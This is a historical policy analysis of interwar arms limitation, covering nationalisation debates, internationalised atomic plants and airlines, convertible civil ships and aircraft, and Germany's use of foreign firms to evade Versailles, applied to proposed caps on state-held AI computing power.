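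The three senators who opposed nationalisation also warned that towns with a government arms plant would press Congress to keep it busy whether or not the country needed the weapons, and that managers would want high output to keep the cost of each weapon down. The majority replied that the government already made its own rifles and half its naval vessels without overloading the services. They could also point to preliminary studies suggesting that a cruiser built in a navy yard in 1927 cost about $2.1 million less than one built in a private yard. Neither side had much evidence about how a government monopoly would behave under a treaty limit.

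The majority's plan covered all warships, armour plate, gun forgings and projectiles, and enough plant for the Army's powder and small arms. It left out aircraft because their design was still changing too fast. It provided only for peacetime needs. In a war, the government would install specialised tools it had stockpiled in private factories so that they could make munitions. The plan would therefore have kept private capacity in reserve and probably made it faster to convert, which is the opposite of what a treaty partner would want.

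Congress did not nationalise the industry. In 1935 it passed a neutrality law that banned arms exports to countries at war and created the registration and licensing system the United States later described to the League. The Secretary of State announced that some companies had failed to register. The committee unanimously found grounds for a serious case against the firms, including payments to foreign officials that amounted to bribery, but conceded that the evidence did not show that arms makers alone had started wars.

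Public ownership still has advocates. An opinion piece in Compact urges the Trump administration to revive Nye's programme by buying 51 percent of each of the five largest US defence contractors and letting Congress appoint public representatives to their boards. This would be milder than the 1936 plan, because private investors would keep 49 percent of each company and would still profit from further sales.

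### The British Royal Commission

The Royal Commission held 22 public sessions, according to Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial*, a campaign group's history of the inquiry. Two former ministers of munitions, David Lloyd George and Christopher Addison, called for a state monopoly. Addison argued that private firms had failed to make enough arms in the First World War until the government took control of production in 1915.

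The firms' own testimony weakened their case. Harry McGowan, chairman of Imperial Chemical Industries, admitted that his company sold chemicals to both Japan and China during their conflict and said he did not object. One commissioner, Spender, later wrote that he had thought the scandals much less serious until he heard the evidence for the defence.

Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet secretary, defended private manufacture and tried to show that Britain's part in the arms trade was modest, calculating its share in 1934 at 11.1 percent. Edgerton (2008) points out in *The British military-industrial complex in history* that Hankey had left out exports within the empire and chosen a convenient year. By the same measure, Britain had been the world's largest exporter from 1929 to 1931, with a share of up to 28.1 percent. An authority should expect similarly selective figures when a government reports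 on an industry it depends on.

But Edgerton also finds that people who wanted to nationalise Britain's private arms industry seldom paid enough attention to how the existing state arsenals worked. These already made most of the country's small arms and many of its explosives, heavy guns and ships' hulls, and campaigners could have looked there for evidence that state factories were easier to control.

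The commission reported in the autumn of 1936. It unanimously wanted more state control but rejected a state monopoly, both for Britain and, in the conditions of the time, as an international policy. *British Findings*, a United Press Association report from before publication, gives two of its reasons, that a state monopoly would need a special reserve of labour and that it might draw arms production into party politics. The commission also thought that an international agreement to limit arms would do most to reduce the objections to the arms trade, a view that The Spectator's *The State and the Arms Industry* (1936) noted with approval. Campaigners had hoped that removing the private makers would make limits easier, but the commissioners expected limits to come first and shrink the makers' trade.

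Ministers accepted the commission's conclusion against a monopoly in May 1937, according to British Official Wireless' *Partial Acceptance*. The commission had also recommended a Ministry of Supply, which Hankey opposed. He prepared the government's response and left out recommendations that contradicted existing policy, according to *Arming All Sides*. Britain did not create the ministry until 1939. Meanwhile, the opposition MP Philip Noel-Baker told the Commons that the government was buying about £80 million of munitions in a single year, mostly from private firms (Hansard).

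Packard (2009), in *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments*, studied relations between the British government and arms firms from 1918 to 1936 and found the government closer to indifferent to the firms than captured by them. Governments put national interests before those of the manufacturers and never made a specific policy to help them adjust to peace. Policymakers rarely accepted that private manufacture was immoral, but they objected to the League's plans mainly because comprehensive international controls seemed a far greater risk to British security.

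Individual businessmen did have influence. *Planning and profits* (Miller, 2015) describes a small group around the industrialist Lord Weir who advised on war production, gained access to secret information and used it to build up their own businesses cheaply. Firms outside the group formed a ring that fixed the prices of British warships, and the Admiralty did not close it down until 1941. Miller also thinks the group's advice to the state was honest and useful. His evidence fits the claim about profits better than the claim that firms blocked disarmament.

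### What exports paid for

A country that buys few weapons in peacetime may struggle to keep its arms factories open, but private firms could use foreign orders to keep them running. The US War Department encouraged American firms to sell modern equipment abroad for this reason. The Nye Committee quoted a general who thought it vastly more important to keep du Pont making military propellants than to protect the secrets of their manufacture. Other countries therefore got American improvements so that American factories would be ready for the next war.

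Under a cap, this reserve is a problem for the other parties. Suppose a treaty lets a country replace 40 guns a year, and its only gun works makes 200 and exports 160. If the government breaks the treaty, it can keep all 200. Nationalising the works would not remove this risk unless the state also stopped exporting, and then it would have to pay for idle machines and workers or give up most of the capacity.

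The reserve was probably valuable. Edgerton argues that Britain converted relatively little civilian industry to arms production in the Second World War and relied mostly on new specialised plant and the expansion of existing arms firms. According to Packard, British planners between the wars had expected more from ordinary manufacturers.

Abolition would also have hurt countries with no arms industry, the problem the Covenant had raised. But private trade gave these countries less independence than it seemed to, because nearly all the governments in the League's 1938 survey licensed arms exports and so could block private sales.

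The most basic objection to public ownership is that a state can break a limit in its own factories. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then expanded a secret programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a state organisation with a civilian cover. No private manufacturer had to lobby for this. Public ownership can remove a firm's reason to oppose a limit, but the government may have its own reasons to cheat, and there is no longer an outside supplier who might reveal what it ordered.

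### Atomic plants under an international owner

In 1946 an American committee proposed avoiding this problem by having an international authority, instead of each state, own the dangerous plants. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led its five consultants, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, started from the premise that inspection was weak.

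Most of the steps for producing reactor fuel are the same as those for producing bomb material, and one plant can do both. If governments or private firms ran such plants, inspectors would have to establish that no material was missing and guess what the owner intended. This would require many inspectors with free access to every site, which would cause constant friction with their hosts. The consultants also doubted that able scientists would make a career of policing other people's work. Without such scientists, the inspectors would soon know less than the people they inspected. And as long as countries owned the plants, each would be tempted to build more in case its rivals broke the agreement.

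The consultants therefore divided atomic work by how dangerous it was. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, and would own and run the plants that turned them into material usable in bombs. Countries and firms could get licences for safer work, such as research with small quantities or the use of radioactive materials in medicine.

This made violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may enrich uranium, any enrichment plant that belongs to somebody else is illegal, whatever its owner says it is for. Inspectors would still have to search for hidden mines and plants, but they would no longer have to judge the purpose of thousands of legal ones. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries. A government could seize those on its territory, but everyone would know at once, and other countries could use the plants on theirs.

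The plan depended on correctly separating safe work from dangerous work. The consultants hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel, which meant mixing in other forms of the same element so that it would be hard to use in a bomb. They were too optimistic about plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but was less firm about ownership, asking for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. His main addition was swift punishment for countries that broke the rules, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once an adequate system was working.

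Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later and proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each would enforce the ban through its own laws. The Soviet government objected to losing its veto. It also expected Western countries to control the Authority, which would have owned plants and directed an important industry on Soviet territory while the Americans still had the only bombs. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

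It is uncertain whether a better offer would have succeeded. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists tested one four years later. He may have been unwilling to stop on any terms. But the American terms gave him little reason to stop, because they required him to open his country to the Authority before the United States gave up anything comparable.

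In their 2021 study, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe drew lessons from the episode for other dangerous technologies. They concluded that radical plans for international control can win wide support when people see a technology as a threat to their existence, but that some of this support is shallow or cynical. Secrecy probably did harm, and technical experts mattered a great deal but needed political skill. They also found that governments muddled through more than they followed a grand strategy. The study gives some reason to take proposals for joint ownership seriously, but much less reason to expect governments to adopt them.

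### Jointly owned AI computing

Recent proposals for AI borrow the idea of joint ownership, usually among allies. In the 2025 paper that suggested the chip registry, Belfield also proposed that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs in a partnership with private firms. He argued that this would be more legitimate and secure than leaving the runs to large technology companies or a single state.

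Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar offered another model the same year in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work. Intelsat, founded in 1964, was an international organisation that owned and ran a global system of communications satellites. The United States began with a 61 percent share, held through a private company, and other countries invested in return for a vote and a share of the benefits. MacAskill and Hadshar thought AGI would resemble satellite communications more than atomic bombs, because most of its uses would be commercial.

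Their model deals with a weakness of the Baruch Plan by giving the leading country a large share from the start. But a group of allies cannot do what the Atomic Development Authority was supposed to do. If China stays outside, it faces a bigger rival whose computing power is now under government control. Chips are also harder to bring under one owner than uranium was in 1946, because firms already own most of them and use them for ordinary business. An authority that owned only the largest data centres would still have to supervise the rest.

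Merging projects could also give too much power to whoever controls the result. Hadshar and Tom Davidson made this objection in 2024 in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* On balance, they opposed a single project. They accepted that it might be easier to protect from theft, but thought it would remove the checks competing developers place on one another.

Ordinary nationalisation can put a state over its cap. In the earlier hypothetical country, the government holds 100,000 chips, which is its full allowance, and firms hold 900,000. If the state took over the firms' chips, it would hold ten times its cap and have to dispose of 900,000 chips or negotiate a much higher limit. A higher limit would at least bring every chip into the count, but the government could then use all of them at once, whereas before it could call on only a fifth of the private ones. Joint ownership avoids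 this only if no member can take control of the chips on its own territory, which is why the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants cared so much about where the plants would be located.

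## Private capacity that a government can convert or requisition

A government can keep within its cap and still use ships, aircraft and computers that firms in its own country lawfully own, by contract or by order. How much this adds to its capacity depends partly on how long conversion takes, how well the converted item does its new job, and how visible the conversion is. A liner with guns on its deck, for example, makes a poor cruiser. If a conversion takes six weeks and a rival notices after two, the rival has four weeks to respond before it is complete.

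Even poor substitutes matter when a cap is very low. Suppose country A has 100 airliners, country B has 30, and a converted airliner can do 40 percent of a bomber's work. If a treaty allows each country 500 bombers, A has the equivalent of 540 and B has the equivalent of 512, a difference of about 5 percent. If the treaty abolishes bombers, A has the equivalent of 40 and B has the equivalent of 12, so A is more than three times as strong. Delegates at the Disarmament Conference in Geneva faced this problem when they tried to limit air forces.

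### Airliners as potential bombers

The League's draft disarmament treaty of 1930 would have limited the number and total horsepower of military aeroplanes, but it did not limit airlines. France argued in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) that a country could turn a civil aircraft into a military one just by arming it. If so, states with large airlines would gain from any deep cut in air forces, and their neighbours would hesitate to accept one.

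British writers had worried about this for a decade. Holman (2009), in *World police for world peace*, recounts that Brigadier-General P.R.C. Groves pointed out in 1922 that Britain's airlines were fewer and weaker than those on the Continent. Groves wanted the government to subsidise them so that they could form the basis of a huge wartime bomber fleet, which would cost less than expanding the Royal Air Force. Other governments feared that their neighbours would do the same.

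Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and a leading member of the British government, made the same point in *A Fear for the Future*, a 1932 speech to the House of Commons. He wanted to abolish the world's air forces if possible, but said civil aviation would still contain the "potential bombers". He also said that people talked about international control of civil aviation, but nobody had investigated it or knew quite what it meant.

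In May 1932 Germany asked the disarmament conference's Air Commission to class all military aviation as offensive, which would have made such aviation subject to abolition or international ownership. Germany had little to lose from abolition because the Treaty of Versailles had left it with airlines but no air force. The commission refused the request by 22 votes to seven, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932).

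That July the conference agreed to abolish bombing from the air, on condition that governments found a way to make the ban effective. Governments were to limit military aircraft, regulate and publicise civil ones, and put civil aircraft that exceeded certain limits under an international regime. According to de Madariaga's *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (1932), by October a sub-committee had drafted rules on civil aircraft, staff, subsidies and publicity, but had left supervision and the international regime for later.

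### Plans to internationalise the airlines

France proposed that only international unions of states should own large transport aircraft. Companies supervised by the unions would fly the routes, with pilots and directors from the member countries in fair proportions. Governments would promise never to requisition the aircraft, but the League could do so at any time. Smaller civil aircraft would stay in national hands. France suggested limiting their empty weight, and perhaps their engine power, but left the figures blank.

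Under the plan, the aircraft would have stood on airfields belonging to individual states, so a government could have seized any on its territory. Only its promise not to do so would have prevented this, and Baldwin doubted that states would keep promises about air warfare during a war. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants faced the same problem in 1946.

Jonathan Griffin, a British editor, published a more ambitious scheme in 1935. A single corporation, World Airways, would own every civil aircraft and aerodrome in the world, and no country could supply more than a tenth of its staff. Members of the public would buy shares at post offices. World Airways could not insure its property against war, so shareholders everywhere would lose money if war broke out.

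Philip Noel-Baker preferred to watch for conversion and be ready to defeat it. Once governments had disbanded their air forces, an international force of about a thousand aircraft would patrol Europe and keep detachments at aerodromes to watch for airliners being fitted with weapons. He wanted its permanent bases in smaller countries, where no powerful government could seize them.

These plans met commercial and national objections. A British MP asked, in Hansard's *Civil Aviation Internationalisation*, whether ministers had consulted Imperial Airways and the aircraft makers about the harm to their business. Baldwin told the Commons the following month that international control must not hamper the development of aviation (Hansard, 1933). This condition was hard to meet because faster and larger airliners also made better bombers. In *Regulation of Aviation*, a press report of February 1933,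 the American delegate Hugh Gibson called the proposed control neither feasible nor desirable for his country because of its geographical position.

Britain submitted its own rules for civil aviation with a draft treaty on 16 March 1933. The Air Commission met the next day and had not met again by April 1936, when a minister told the Commons that no progress on supervision was possible at the time (Hansard, 1936). The collapse of the wider conference would probably have ended these plans anyway. But governments had also asked for controls that would stop airliners from being converted into bombers without restricting the airlines, and nobody had designed any.

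### How good a bomber an airliner made

Fleet figures that governments sent to the League of Nations suggest that many civil aircraft were useless as bombers. According to the League's *Collection of Replies to the Questionnaires* (1932), the United States had 10,673 civil aeroplanes at the start of 1932. Airlines owned only 561 of the 7,547 that held federal licences, and individuals owned more than half. Most were open-cockpit machines with room for one to three people. Only 885 were landplanes with closed cabins and at least five places. Counting every civil aircraft as a possible bomber would have overstated the reserve about tenfold.

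The American delegation also wrote that its government neither encouraged builders to add features of military value nor asked whether they had. It offered this as evidence that civil and military aviation were separate. But a government that does not ask cannot assure its neighbours that the features are absent.

Noel-Baker expected converted airliners to be greatly inferior to the specialised fighters of his international force. He may have been right, but even a slow aircraft with a modest bomb load can do a lot of damage to a city that has no fighters to defend it.

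Later military use of airliner designs had mixed results. Germany used the Junkers Ju 52, a three-engined airliner, as a stopgap bomber, and some took part in the destruction of Guernica in 1937. These were built at the factory as a military version, and the German air force replaced them with purpose-built bombers as soon as it could. The Focke-Wulf Fw 200, another airliner, became a serious threat to Atlantic shipping after 1940, but its airframe was designed for an airliner's loads, and the fuselages of several broke on landing.

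Airliners were most useful to a military for moving troops, which required almost no conversion. In 1936 Ju 52s carried more than 13,000 of Franco's soldiers from Morocco to Spain, an airlift that was decisive early in the civil war. The French test, which depended on whether an aircraft had been fitted with weapons, would not have covered this use.

### Guns on merchant ships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Article XIV was meant to keep the conversion of merchant ships into warships slow. As printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), it banned peacetime preparations in merchant ships for weapons that would convert them into warships, except "the necessary stiffening of decks" for guns of up to six inches.

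The exception was a substantial concession because it allowed owners to do some of the slow work of conversion in advance. Shipyards can mount guns on a finished ship fairly quickly, but it is easier to strengthen the decks while building it. Article XI also exempted troop transports and other support ships from its size limit, provided they were not built as fighting ships or taken under government control in peacetime for fighting.

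The British navy requisitioned the liner *Rawalpindi* in August 1939, fitted it with eight old six-inch guns and had it on patrol by October. In November two German battleships sank it in less than an hour. Ships like it were still useful for stopping unarmed merchant vessels, a job that would otherwise have required real cruisers. Conversion took weeks and produced ships that were much worse than real warships, but only in some kinds of fighting.

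The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930) copied the merchant-ship clause and added a duty to report the name and tonnage of every ship with stiffened decks. Other governments would then at least have known the size of the reserve. The draft also banned preparations for weapons in civil aircraft, without exception. Military aircraft or staff that a government lent to an airline still counted against the government's cap, so it could not hide part of its air force in an airline.

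Article XVII of the Washington treaty barred a country at war from using warships that its yards were building for another country. Britain had requisitioned two battleships meant for the Ottoman Empire in August 1914. Such a ban applies just when a government has most reason to ignore it. Rules about preparations can be more effective, because other states can object to decks stiffened for guns years before a war.

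### Who owns AI computing power

Civilian capacity supplemented most air forces and navies in the 1930s, but it makes up most of the total in AI computing. Epoch AI found that companies' share of the computing power in its dataset rose from under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 to about 15 percent. The rest had mixed ownership. If governments could call on a fifth of the private capacity, they would gain slightly more than the whole public sector owned in 2025.

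The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, and companies are less likely than public bodies to publish details of their systems, so the private share may be higher than these figures suggest. Universities count as public, so governments themselves hold less than the public share. But systems owned by a state-owned telecoms company would apparently count as private, because the owner is a company. This matters in China, where such companies run large data centres.

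The institute's 2026 data on chip owners also show that a handful of American cloud and internet companies hold most of the world's AI computing power. Individual company machines can also be much more powerful than government ones. In early 2025, El Capitan, the US Energy Department's supercomputer for nuclear weapons work, had about 22 percent of the computing power of Colossus, which the company xAI had built in Memphis.

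Ownership is also getting harder to classify. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced that Nvidia and Oracle would build Solstice, a system of 100,000 Nvidia chips, at the department's Argonne laboratory. The partnership relies partly on private investment. Parties to a cap on state-held chips would have to agree whether a system like this belonged to the government.

### Contracts and compulsory orders

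Governments usually get private computing power by paying for it. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle the right to compete for up to $9 billion of cloud work through 2028. Under such a contract, an agency can order more capacity without a new procurement. But if other customers have taken the chips, the agency has to wait unless it reserved some in advance.

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US government can also place "rated" orders, which a firm must generally accept and fill before its other business. The Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system for most industrial goods. A firm that breaks a commercial contract to fill a rated order has legal protection against claims for damages. Congress has to renew most of the Act's powers periodically.

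The rules let a supplier reject a rated order for something it produces only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. If it has sold some in that time, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity it sold. A company that uses all its chips for its own models might therefore have a defence that a cloud company would lack. It is unclear whether this defence would work in practice, because the rules were written with factories in mind and a president could look for another legal power.

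China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which Xi Jinping raised to a national strategy in the mid-2010s, aims to make civilian technology and industry available to the armed forces. In 2015 China adopted standards to make new civilian ships, including container ships and vehicle carriers, suitable for military use. The Washington powers tried to limit this kind of peacetime preparation, although their clause covered only preparations for weapons. A 2010 Chinese mobilisation law also lets the state requisition civilian resources in an emergency, with compensation for the owners.

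In peacetime the Chinese armed forces seem to rely heavily on ordinary purchases. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2025 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined nearly 3,000 AI-related military contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State defence groups were still leading suppliers, but many contracts went to smaller firms and universities outside those groups. This is evidence that the military can buy from a wide range of suppliers, but it does not show how quickly the state could take over a commercial data centre.

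### How quickly a data centre can change hands

An AI chip needs no alteration to work for a government, so for some jobs its conversion time is nearly zero. If a government took over a single cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents to train a model on public data, the cluster would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days at 40 percent of peak speed. That amount of computation is a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The government could then return the chips and keep the model, and an inspector who arrived the following month would find an ordinary commercial data centre. A converted bomber, by contrast, is useful only while it stays converted.

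Such a takeover would also be hard to see from outside, because the building and its power supply would stay the same. If the company gave up chips it had been using for its own research, there would be no customers to complain.

Training a large model usually requires very fast links between chips, so ten clusters of 10,000 chips in different cities are less useful for training one than a single cluster of 100,000. Counting chips would therefore overstate what a government could gain by assembling a large system from many small owners.

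Classified work takes longer to move to commercial systems. US officials must accredit a commercial system as secure enough before an agency can put classified data on it. Microsoft told Bloomberg in May 2024 that it had spent 18 months preparing an isolated version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for the intelligence agencies, which still had to accredit it. Microsoft announced approval for all levels of classified data in April 2025. The chips probably accounted for little of this delay.

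Getting a product onto classified networks can also take months after the contract. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 press reports still described Anthropic's Claude as the only one of these companies' models in use on the military's classified networks. That January, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had set a target of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. Part of the delay is therefore a choice, and in an emergency officials could shorten it by accepting more risk.

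Companies can also refuse. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The Guardian also reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere. Microsoft is a foreign company, so Israel had less power over it than it would over a domestic one.

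In February 2026, U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The six-month phase-out suggests that replacing a supplier is slow even when a government has willing alternatives.

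But both refusals concerned services and models, and a government that only wanted chips would have found them easier to get. AI developers often rent their chips from cloud companies, which may be willing to rent them to the government instead. Refusal is a serious obstacle only if most large chip owners refuse together or the law protects them from compulsory orders.

### What a cap on state-held computing would bind

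If a cap on a government's computing power left out private data centres, it would mainly limit work that the government will not entrust to a company. Nuclear weapons laboratories and codebreaking agencies run their own computers partly because they do this kind of work.

What the cap covers depends on how the parties define "state-held". Amazon has run a separate cloud for the US intelligence agencies since 2014. If Amazon owns and operates the servers, they fall outside the cap, even though no bank or retailer can use them.

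A possible remedy comes from the 1930 draft, which counted military aircraft against the cap even when an airline flew them. A treaty on computing could likewise count any servers that a government has accredited for secret work or reserved for its own use. Governments keep records of these accreditations and reservations but would be reluctant to show them to a rival. The rule would still miss a training run on public data, which needs no accreditation and could finish before anyone outside the company knew the government had ordered it.

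## Supply from abroad: foreign subsidiaries and brokers

A government under a limit can also turn to firms in other countries, where the inspectors who check its own factories usually have no right to go. Germany did this after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles, in force from January 1920, cut its army to 100,000 men and denied it tanks, submarines and an air force. Over the next thirteen years German companies developed guns in Sweden, designed submarines in the Netherlands and tested tanks in the Soviet Union.

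Article 168 of the Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany to make arms only in factories that the Allies had approved, and required it to close every other plant for the manufacture, storage or design of war material within three months. Article 170 banned arms imports and production for export (U.S. State Department, *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)*). Article 191 forbade the construction or acquisition of any submarine "in Germany", even for commercial purposes (U.S. State Department, *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*).

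Read literally, these articles left open what a German firm could do abroad. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, concluded that making forbidden weapons abroad through private firms was apparently a legal way around the treaty, even if the German military subsidised the work. American prosecutors at Nuremberg had argued otherwise in December 1947. Their opening statement against Krupp's managers, in Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for NMT 10*, called the firm's Dutch submarine office an obvious breach of Articles 168, 170 and 179, the last of which barred Germany from sending military missions abroad. That argument is stronger for the German naval officer who joined submarine trials in Japan than for the civilian designers in The Hague.

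### Krupp in Sweden

Krupp, of Essen, had been Germany's main arms maker during the war. Afterwards the Allies allowed it to make only guns with a calibre above 17 centimetres. Krupp soon signed an agreement to share its knowledge of gun steel with Bofors, a Swedish arms company, and to license Bofors to copy some of its guns. In return, Krupp's employees could enter the Swedish works at any time and ask for any information they wanted.

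Bofors also took over gun contracts with the Netherlands and Denmark that Krupp could no longer fill from Germany. It made experimental ammunition for armoured vehicles and fired it in front of German officers. These details come from a history that Krupp's artillery department compiled in 1943 and the prosecutors later quoted.

Sources differ on how much of Bofors Krupp owned. Time's *World War* puts its share at one third, while Burns and Urquidi write that Krupp controlled the company from 1925 to 1935. Both could be right if the other shares were spread among many owners. The agreement was probably worth more to Krupp than the shares, because it got German engineers into the factory.

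In 1935 Sweden passed a law against foreign control of its arms firms. Krupp sold its stake to a Swedish group just before the law took effect, and its staff went home to Essen. By then Hitler had openly renounced the Versailles limits, so Krupp could do the same work in Germany, which hardly needed the Swedish channel any more.

### Submarines from a Dutch drawing office

In 1920 Krupp's Germania shipyard in Kiel sold submarine blueprints to Japan with the German navy's approval. The shipyard's chief submarine designer, Hans Techel, supervised construction at the Kawasaki yard.

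Two years later Germania and two other German yards founded the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), an engineering office in the Netherlands. It looked like a Dutch company, but Techel and other designers from Kiel staffed it and the German navy subsidised it. According to the navy's secret history, which the prosecutors quoted, the purpose was to keep a German submarine office together and give it practice through work for other navies.

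IvS gained practice by having foreign yards build its designs. A Dutch yard built two submarines to its designs for Turkey in 1927. The German shipbuilder Vulkan bought a large share in a yard at Turku in Finland, which then built IvS designs for the Finnish navy with German skilled workers and equipment. Around 1930 this yard and another at Cádiz in Spain each started a submarine that no government had ordered. The 250-ton Finnish boat became the model for the German submarines U-1 to U-24, and the 750-ton Spanish boat for U-25 and U-26. Finland and Turkey eventually bought the two boats, so Germany had tested both designs without owning either vessel.

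This was hard to keep secret. In late 1939, Maurice Prendergast described the Dutch office and the foreign yards in *The Navy*, a British magazine. He also recalled rumours from around 1930 that German patriotic societies were trying to get submarines built abroad, according to the summary of his article in Papers Past's *German U-Boats*. A submarine on a slipway with no buyer was bound to attract attention, but no inspectorate was responsible for finding out whose it was.

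### Tanks that left Germany as tractors

Rheinmetall, a Düsseldorf firm, was only partly private. In the late 1920s a German state holding company owned most of its shares. According to Rheinmetall's own anniversary history, the firm built two 16-ton tanks with 7.5-centimetre guns and called them "large tractors". Krupp and Daimler-Benz built two each. All six arrived in July 1929 at Kama, a secret German-Soviet tank school on the Volga. Lighter Rheinmetall tanks with 3.7-centimetre guns followed in June 1930.

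The firms declared the vehicles as agricultural machinery to get round the export ban. Max Ludwig, a retired general, had suggested that Germany deliver tracked chassis as tractors and have them completed in the Soviet Union. This scheme was much closer to an outright violation than the work at Bofors, because Article 171 prohibited making tanks in Germany and Article 170 prohibited exporting them.

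Rheinmetall took over an arms factory at Solothurn in Switzerland in 1929, where its engineers could develop automatic weapons outside the limits of the Treaty of Versailles. Solothurn sold a light machine gun to Austria and Hungary. Aircraft makers did the same on a larger scale. Junkers opened a plant in Russia, Heinkel worked in Sweden, Dornier in Switzerland and Rohrbach in Denmark.

The tanks from Kama contributed less to later German tanks than one might expect. The light model's front-mounted engine fell out of favour, so the engineers did not try to fix its faults. Heavy tanks with several turrets were also abandoned. Kama was more useful for training. Its crews learned to drive, shoot and use radios in vehicles their army could not lawfully possess. After the school closed in September 1933, the tanks went back to Germany, where they were used to train more crews.

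### What the Allied inspectors could reach

The Allies supervised German disarmament through three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, one each for land, naval and air forces. Members could go to "any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked, according to the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*. Germany had to pay the commissions' costs and hand over the documents they needed.

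The military commission had 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men. Its engineers found roughly twice as many arms plants as the German authorities had reported. By 1924 inspectors had visited nearly 7,000 factories and cleared 6,920 of them to reopen. Francis Bingham, the British general in charge of this work, admitted that the owners might be able to return them to war production.

Much of what the inspectors saw was dual-use. Bingham found that nearly the same machines made sporting and military rifles. Another British general, John Morgan, asked whether a field kitchen or an unbored ingot of gun steel counted as war material. Some German liaison officers also failed to turn up for visits, which gave the officer in charge of the site an excuse to refuse entry.

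The commissions were formally responsible only for treaty terms with a deadline, which made up about half of the military terms. These included the order to close unapproved factories but not the bans on arms imports and submarines. The treaty's drafters expected the League of Nations to take over permanent supervision but did not settle who would supervise in the meantime.

Foreign orders complicated the inspectors' work. In 1920, for example, the naval commission discovered a German firm making conning towers for submarines, supposedly for a Dutch company. The German authorities refused to let the commission examine the drawings or to stop the work. The Allies complained under Article 191, but Burns and Urquidi call this argument tenuous, since a conning tower for export is not a German submarine. The bans on making war material for export look like a better basis for the complaint. Even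 if the Allies had won, they could not have followed the towers to the Netherlands.

Inspections nearly stopped in 1923, after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr. They resumed with a general inspection in September 1924, when the military commission made almost 800 visits in six weeks. The naval commission closed that month and the military one in January 1927. When Rheinmetall's "tractors" left for the Volga in 1929, no Allied inspectors remained in Germany to examine them.

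The inspectors' departure also affected enforcement. Under Article 213 the League's Council could order an investigation of German armaments, but it never did. In 1933 France compiled a dossier on German rearmament and asked Britain to check it. The War Office agreed with about 90 percent of the evidence. But the foreign secretary, John Simon, told the French that Britain's information came from secret sources that it would not offer as proof, and his government dissuaded France from taking the case to the League. An inspectorate could have established many of the same facts in public.

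### What the firms saved

Despite all this, Germany had few finished weapons. In February 1927 its army chief told the cabinet about hidden stocks of 350,000 rifles and 12,000 machine guns, with enough ammunition for one day of battle. The forces had no tanks or submarines. Krupp delivered its first five production tanks in August 1933 and another hundred in 1934.

The firms had kept designs and staff who knew how to use them. This made the biggest difference for submarines. The first new German submarine entered service on 29 June 1935, eleven days after Britain agreed to let Germany have submarines again, and the navy had twelve by October. Designers had already tested the boats abroad, and yards had been collecting parts for the hulls before the agreement.

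Two navies with no submarines can have different conversion times. If a submarine takes three years to design and test and one year to build, a navy that starts from nothing gives its rivals four years to respond, while one with a tested design gives them a year or less.

The effect was smaller on land. The army had planned since 1925 to expand to about 300,000 men in an emergency, but it took more than 18 months to reach that size after Hitler ordered it in 1933. Weapons were scarce, and the reserves lacked training. Good gun designs could not solve these problems, because the army also needed ammunition and junior officers.

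The firms also exaggerated their part. Gustav Krupp wrote in 1941 that he had kept his company ready as an arms plant since 1919, and that it had duped the Allied "snooping commissions" by making milk cans and cash registers. Defying Versailles was a source of pride in Nazi Germany. A company memorandum of July 1940 made similar claims about years of patriotic losses to persuade the armed forces to pay higher prices. Yet the artillery department's history says that inspectors and informers had left the firm's hands "completely tied" until 1926. Krupp even had to dismiss a senior employee who had tried to save one gun barrel by swapping its number.

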